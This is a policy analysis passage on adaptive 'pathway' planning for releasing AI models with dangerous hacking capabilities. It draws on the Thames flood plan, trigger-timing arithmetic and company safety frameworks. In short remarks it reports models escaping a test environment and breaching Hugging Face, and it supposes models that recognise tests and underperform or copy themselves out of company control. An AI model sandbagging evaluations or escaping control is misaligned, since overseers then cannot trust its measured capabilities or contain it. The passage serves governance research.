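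Possible sequences of policies can be drawn like a metro map. Each policy is a line that ends at its tipping point, and transfer stations show which policies can follow it. In one illustration, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Actions A and D would then work for the rest of the century. Action B would last only about five years before planners had to switch again, and action C would last the century except in one bad scenario. A scorecard beside the map compares the costs and side effects of each route.

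Planners then choose a preferred route, take the steps it needs now, and monitor the signposts. A trigger is the signpost value at which they start the next action.

### The Thames Estuary plan

In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan of this kind to protect London and the Thames Estuary until 2100. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first decade, tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of flood walls and how often the Thames Barrier's movable gates close across the river. The agency wants to close the barrier no more than 50 times a year on average, because more closures would leave too little time for maintenance. According to *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), the agency should raise defences further downstream when the flood level at Southend with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year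 exceeds 5.24 metres.

The agency checks the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. Its policy is to keep the planned heights of the defences and change only the dates. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the first full update brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's successor from 2050 to 2040.

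The decision on the barrier was brought forward because the agency had concluded that planning and approval would take longer, not because of faster sea-level rise. The sea was rising about as fast as the original plan expected, according to *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), and the barrier's successor is still due in 2070. The agency also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream work from 5 years to between 10 and 15.

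The update is good evidence that a public body can revise a long-term plan without abandoning it. It doesn't show that the plan prevents more flooding than a fixed one would, because most of the major works are still to come and there is no second estuary to compare it with. Dewar and colleagues conceded the same about their method. The agency also had decades to correct its mistake about how fast it could act, whereas a government that made the same mistake with AI might have only months.

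### A map for the release decision

A release map needs a standard by which officials can judge when a policy has stopped working. Suppose the government wants 90% (an invented figure) of critical systems protected against a new hacking capability before attackers can download a model that has it. The map could then have five routes.

| Route | What happens | Trigger for leaving | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
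| Watch | Hosted release continues; officials test models, measure the open-weight lag and patching speed, and sign standby contracts | A closed model comes within a set distance of the dangerous level | Prepare |
| Prepare | Defensive investment starts, and selected defenders get early access | Tests confirm the dangerous capability | Hold if defenders should finish before an open equivalent appears; otherwise Surge |
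| Hold | Only selected defenders can use the model | Defenders reach 90%, or fall behind the open-weight lag | Release if they reach 90%; Surge if they fall behind |
| Surge | Emergency money pays for installing patches and disconnecting systems that nobody can patch; restrictions last until an open equivalent appears | Defenders reach 90% | Release |
| Release | The public gets hosted access; officials consider the weights separately | A model nears the next dangerous level | Prepare |

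The map starts with cheap steps that a government can easily stop. Publishing the weights comes last because the government cannot return to Hold afterwards. Other choices can close routes less obviously. For example, a government that lets its standby contracts lapse to save money may reach Surge with nobody to install the patches.

Patching speed matters as much as how far open models lag. If open models are five months behind and defenders need three more months to patch, Hold can meet the standard. If defenders need eight months, Hold still gives them a head start, but the government also needs emergency spending. A map for biological capabilities would need a different standard and much longer response times.

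### How early the trigger has to fire

Whether defenders finish in time depends on a simple subtraction:

margin = open-weight lag − testing time − defence time.

Suppose open models follow in four to seven months, as the AI Security Institute estimated for hacking, testing takes one month, and defence takes an assumed six. The margin is then between 4 − 1 − 6 = −3 months and 7 − 1 − 6 = 0, so defenders finish somewhere between the day attackers get the capability and three months later. Waiting for the dangerous capability to appear is therefore too late, and the trigger may have to fire up to three months before it does.

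At 14 index points a year, capability grows 3.5 points in three months, so the trigger would have to be set 3.5 points below the score at which the dangerous capability appears. If growth doubled, the gap would have to be 7 points.

| Defence time | Margin with a 4-month lag | Margin with a 7-month lag | Lead needed at 14 points a year | Lead needed at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 month | 4 months | none | none |
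| 6 months | −3 months | 0 | up to 3.5 points | up to 7 points |
| 12 months | −9 months | −6 months | up to 10.5 points | up to 21 points |

Organisations in Verizon's 2024 data took roughly two months to fix half of the flaws that attackers were using, so two months is too short for a 90% standard. Faster growth might also shorten the lag. If growth doubled and the lag fell to two months, a six-month defence programme would finish five months late, and the trigger would need a lead of nearly 12 points.

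Testing before release can recover some time. The institute measures the lag from the closed model's release to the open model's release, so a test that finishes before the closed model's planned release date uses none of that lag. The margin then improves to between −2 months and 1 month.

A lead of 3.5 points is small compared with the error in a single score. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-mini, for example, is five points wide. A model whose true score is exactly at the trigger would be measured below it half the time. To catch such a model 95% of the time with errors of that size, officials would have to lower the trigger by another 2.5 points, for a total lead of 6 points, or about five months.

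Capability also rises in steps, with each new model. Suppose a new frontier model appears every four months (an invented figure) and each is exactly on the trend. With a three-month lead, there is a one-in-four chance that no model falls between the trigger and the dangerous level, in which case the capability arrives without warning. Officials could prevent this by lengthening the lead to four months or by testing unfinished models during training. Neither would help much against a sudden jump like the one in hacking ability between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

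An early trigger is therefore partly a forecast and has the same weaknesses as any other forecast. Governments can rely less on forecasting if they respond faster. If standby contracts and rehearsed procedures cut the defence time from six months to three, the margin would be zero even with a four-month lag, and the trigger could be the appearance of the capability itself.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

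AI companies already use triggers in frameworks that describe dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs if it has them. Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, and 11 other companies have since followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. On August 7, 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work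 as an agent. On September 1, the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model.

The confirmation took 25 days, close to the month assumed for testing. If an open-weight equivalent follows four to seven months after August 7, it would arrive between early December 2026 and early March 2027. A six-month defence programme started on September 1 would finish at the very end of that period. The equivalent may arrive later, since the institute measures the lag from public release.

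Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 8, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will treat another threshold, for the automation of AI research, as crossed if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if it sees or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. If a government waited to observe such a doubling, the lead its own trigger needed would already have grown from 3.5 points to 7.

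These thresholds mainly govern what a developer does with its own models. OpenAI secured Astra in August, for example, but this did not patch any hospital's software. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company describes the present as a brief "defender's window" and urges governments to help fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools.

### The coordination gap

In March 2026, Mengesha argued in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies keep too much of this planning to themselves. Each framework names a trigger and an internal decision process, but rivals, cloud providers, hospitals and governments don't know what the others will do once a trigger is reached. Some emergencies also fall between the frameworks' categories, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory, or a model that copies itself out of a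 company's control but can't improve itself further.

Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. Everyone benefits from better preparation, but the cost falls on whichever company slows down or pays for spare capacity. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. In climate experiments Mengesha cites, people stopped contributing to a common defence when they didn't know the threshold for catastrophe, even though they preferred to cooperate.

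The proposed remedy is a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would publish a set of emergency scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts. It might find that a hospital supplier needs six months to install patches while a developer plans to give defenders one month. Companies could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act.

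Parts of this have precedents. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health threats within a set time, and nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying incidents. But Mengesha acknowledges that countries' capacity to carry out the health rules lags behind their formal commitments. These precedents are better evidence that governments can agree on procedures than that they will follow them in a crisis. The registry is only a proposal. Companies could file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and rival states would be reluctant to share theirs. Mengesha suggests starting within one country or between allies and testing the plans in exercises.

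### How triggers fail

Governments can miss a danger because they are measuring something else. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical when its models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, in the incident that Hugging Face disclosed in July. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (2019) proposes four criteria for signposts: relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. The last two conflict because each signpost added to cover another danger makes the set harder to maintain. One compromise is to combine a few capability measures with compulsory incident reports, which can reveal dangers nobody thought to test for.

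#### Gaming the measurements

Dewar and colleagues warned in 1993 that a signpost might reflect a deliberate attempt to mislead. A developer could adjust a model to score just below a threshold, or the model could recognise the test and underperform. A foreign developer could keep a strong open-weight model secret so that the lag looked longer than it was. Keeping tests unpublished would make it harder to adjust a model to the threshold, and retraining the model may expose underperformance, but neither would reveal a secret foreign model. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) therefore recommends both trying to prevent harm and preparing to cope with it wherever people may circumvent the rules.

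#### Rewriting the threshold

Competition gives developers a reason to weaken a threshold as they approach it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to let it consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The earlier version ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company can relax its requirements only if overall risk does not increase.

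In February 2026, Anthropic made a related change to its policy, which had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The new policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI thinks it is better on balance for a company to be honest about such constraints than to leave in place promises it won't fulfil. That is reasonable for a company, but a government can't rely on the original promise when planning its own response.

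Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Tests go out of date quickly, so frequent revision isn't necessarily a sign that a policy is weakening. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to provide for changes to both threshold values and the measurements behind them. It is hard, however, to tell whether a revision corrects a policy or weakens it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) found that prominent AI governance frameworks allow for changes but don't specify what information should prompt them. The paper adds that this isn't always a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate everything.

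In the Thames plan, the agency keeps the heights of the defences fixed and moves the dates. A government could similarly fix the level of protection it wants, such as the 90% standard, and let officials update the tests and warning distances at scheduled reviews. If a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards, that could trigger emergency patching instead of the usual permission for everyone else to lower their standards.

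#### Ignoring the signal

OpenAI's response in August is some evidence that companies will act on a trigger even when doing so is expensive. By August 18 it had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and it estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing costs of the monitored work.

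However, the company had not fully prepared its response. A critic had pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had yet to work out what to do about Critical capabilities, and in August 2026 it was writing a new version of the framework. Accounts also differ on who was watching for the trigger. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

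A signal is harder to ignore when action is the default response to it. Under one of OpenAI's new rules, if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, they must stop the process that caused it. A legislature could do something similar by approving emergency patching money in advance and releasing it when the trigger is reached, unless a minister publishes a reason to withhold it.

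#### Raising false alarms

Lowering a trigger to catch more of the dangerous models also produces more false alarms. Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standard. A government can spend less on them by responding in stages, with cheap preparation at the early trigger and full spending once tests confirm the danger.

In the invented example used earlier for real options, the full defence programme costs 12 units, while preparation costs 4 and later expansion another 10. If one alarm in five is real, launching the full programme every time costs 60 units over five alarms, while responding in stages costs 5 × 4 + 10 = 30. Responding in stages is cheaper as long as fewer than 80% of alarms are real. But the saving is worthwhile only if preparation shortens the remaining work, because each month that repair crews wait for confirmation reduces the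 margin by a month.
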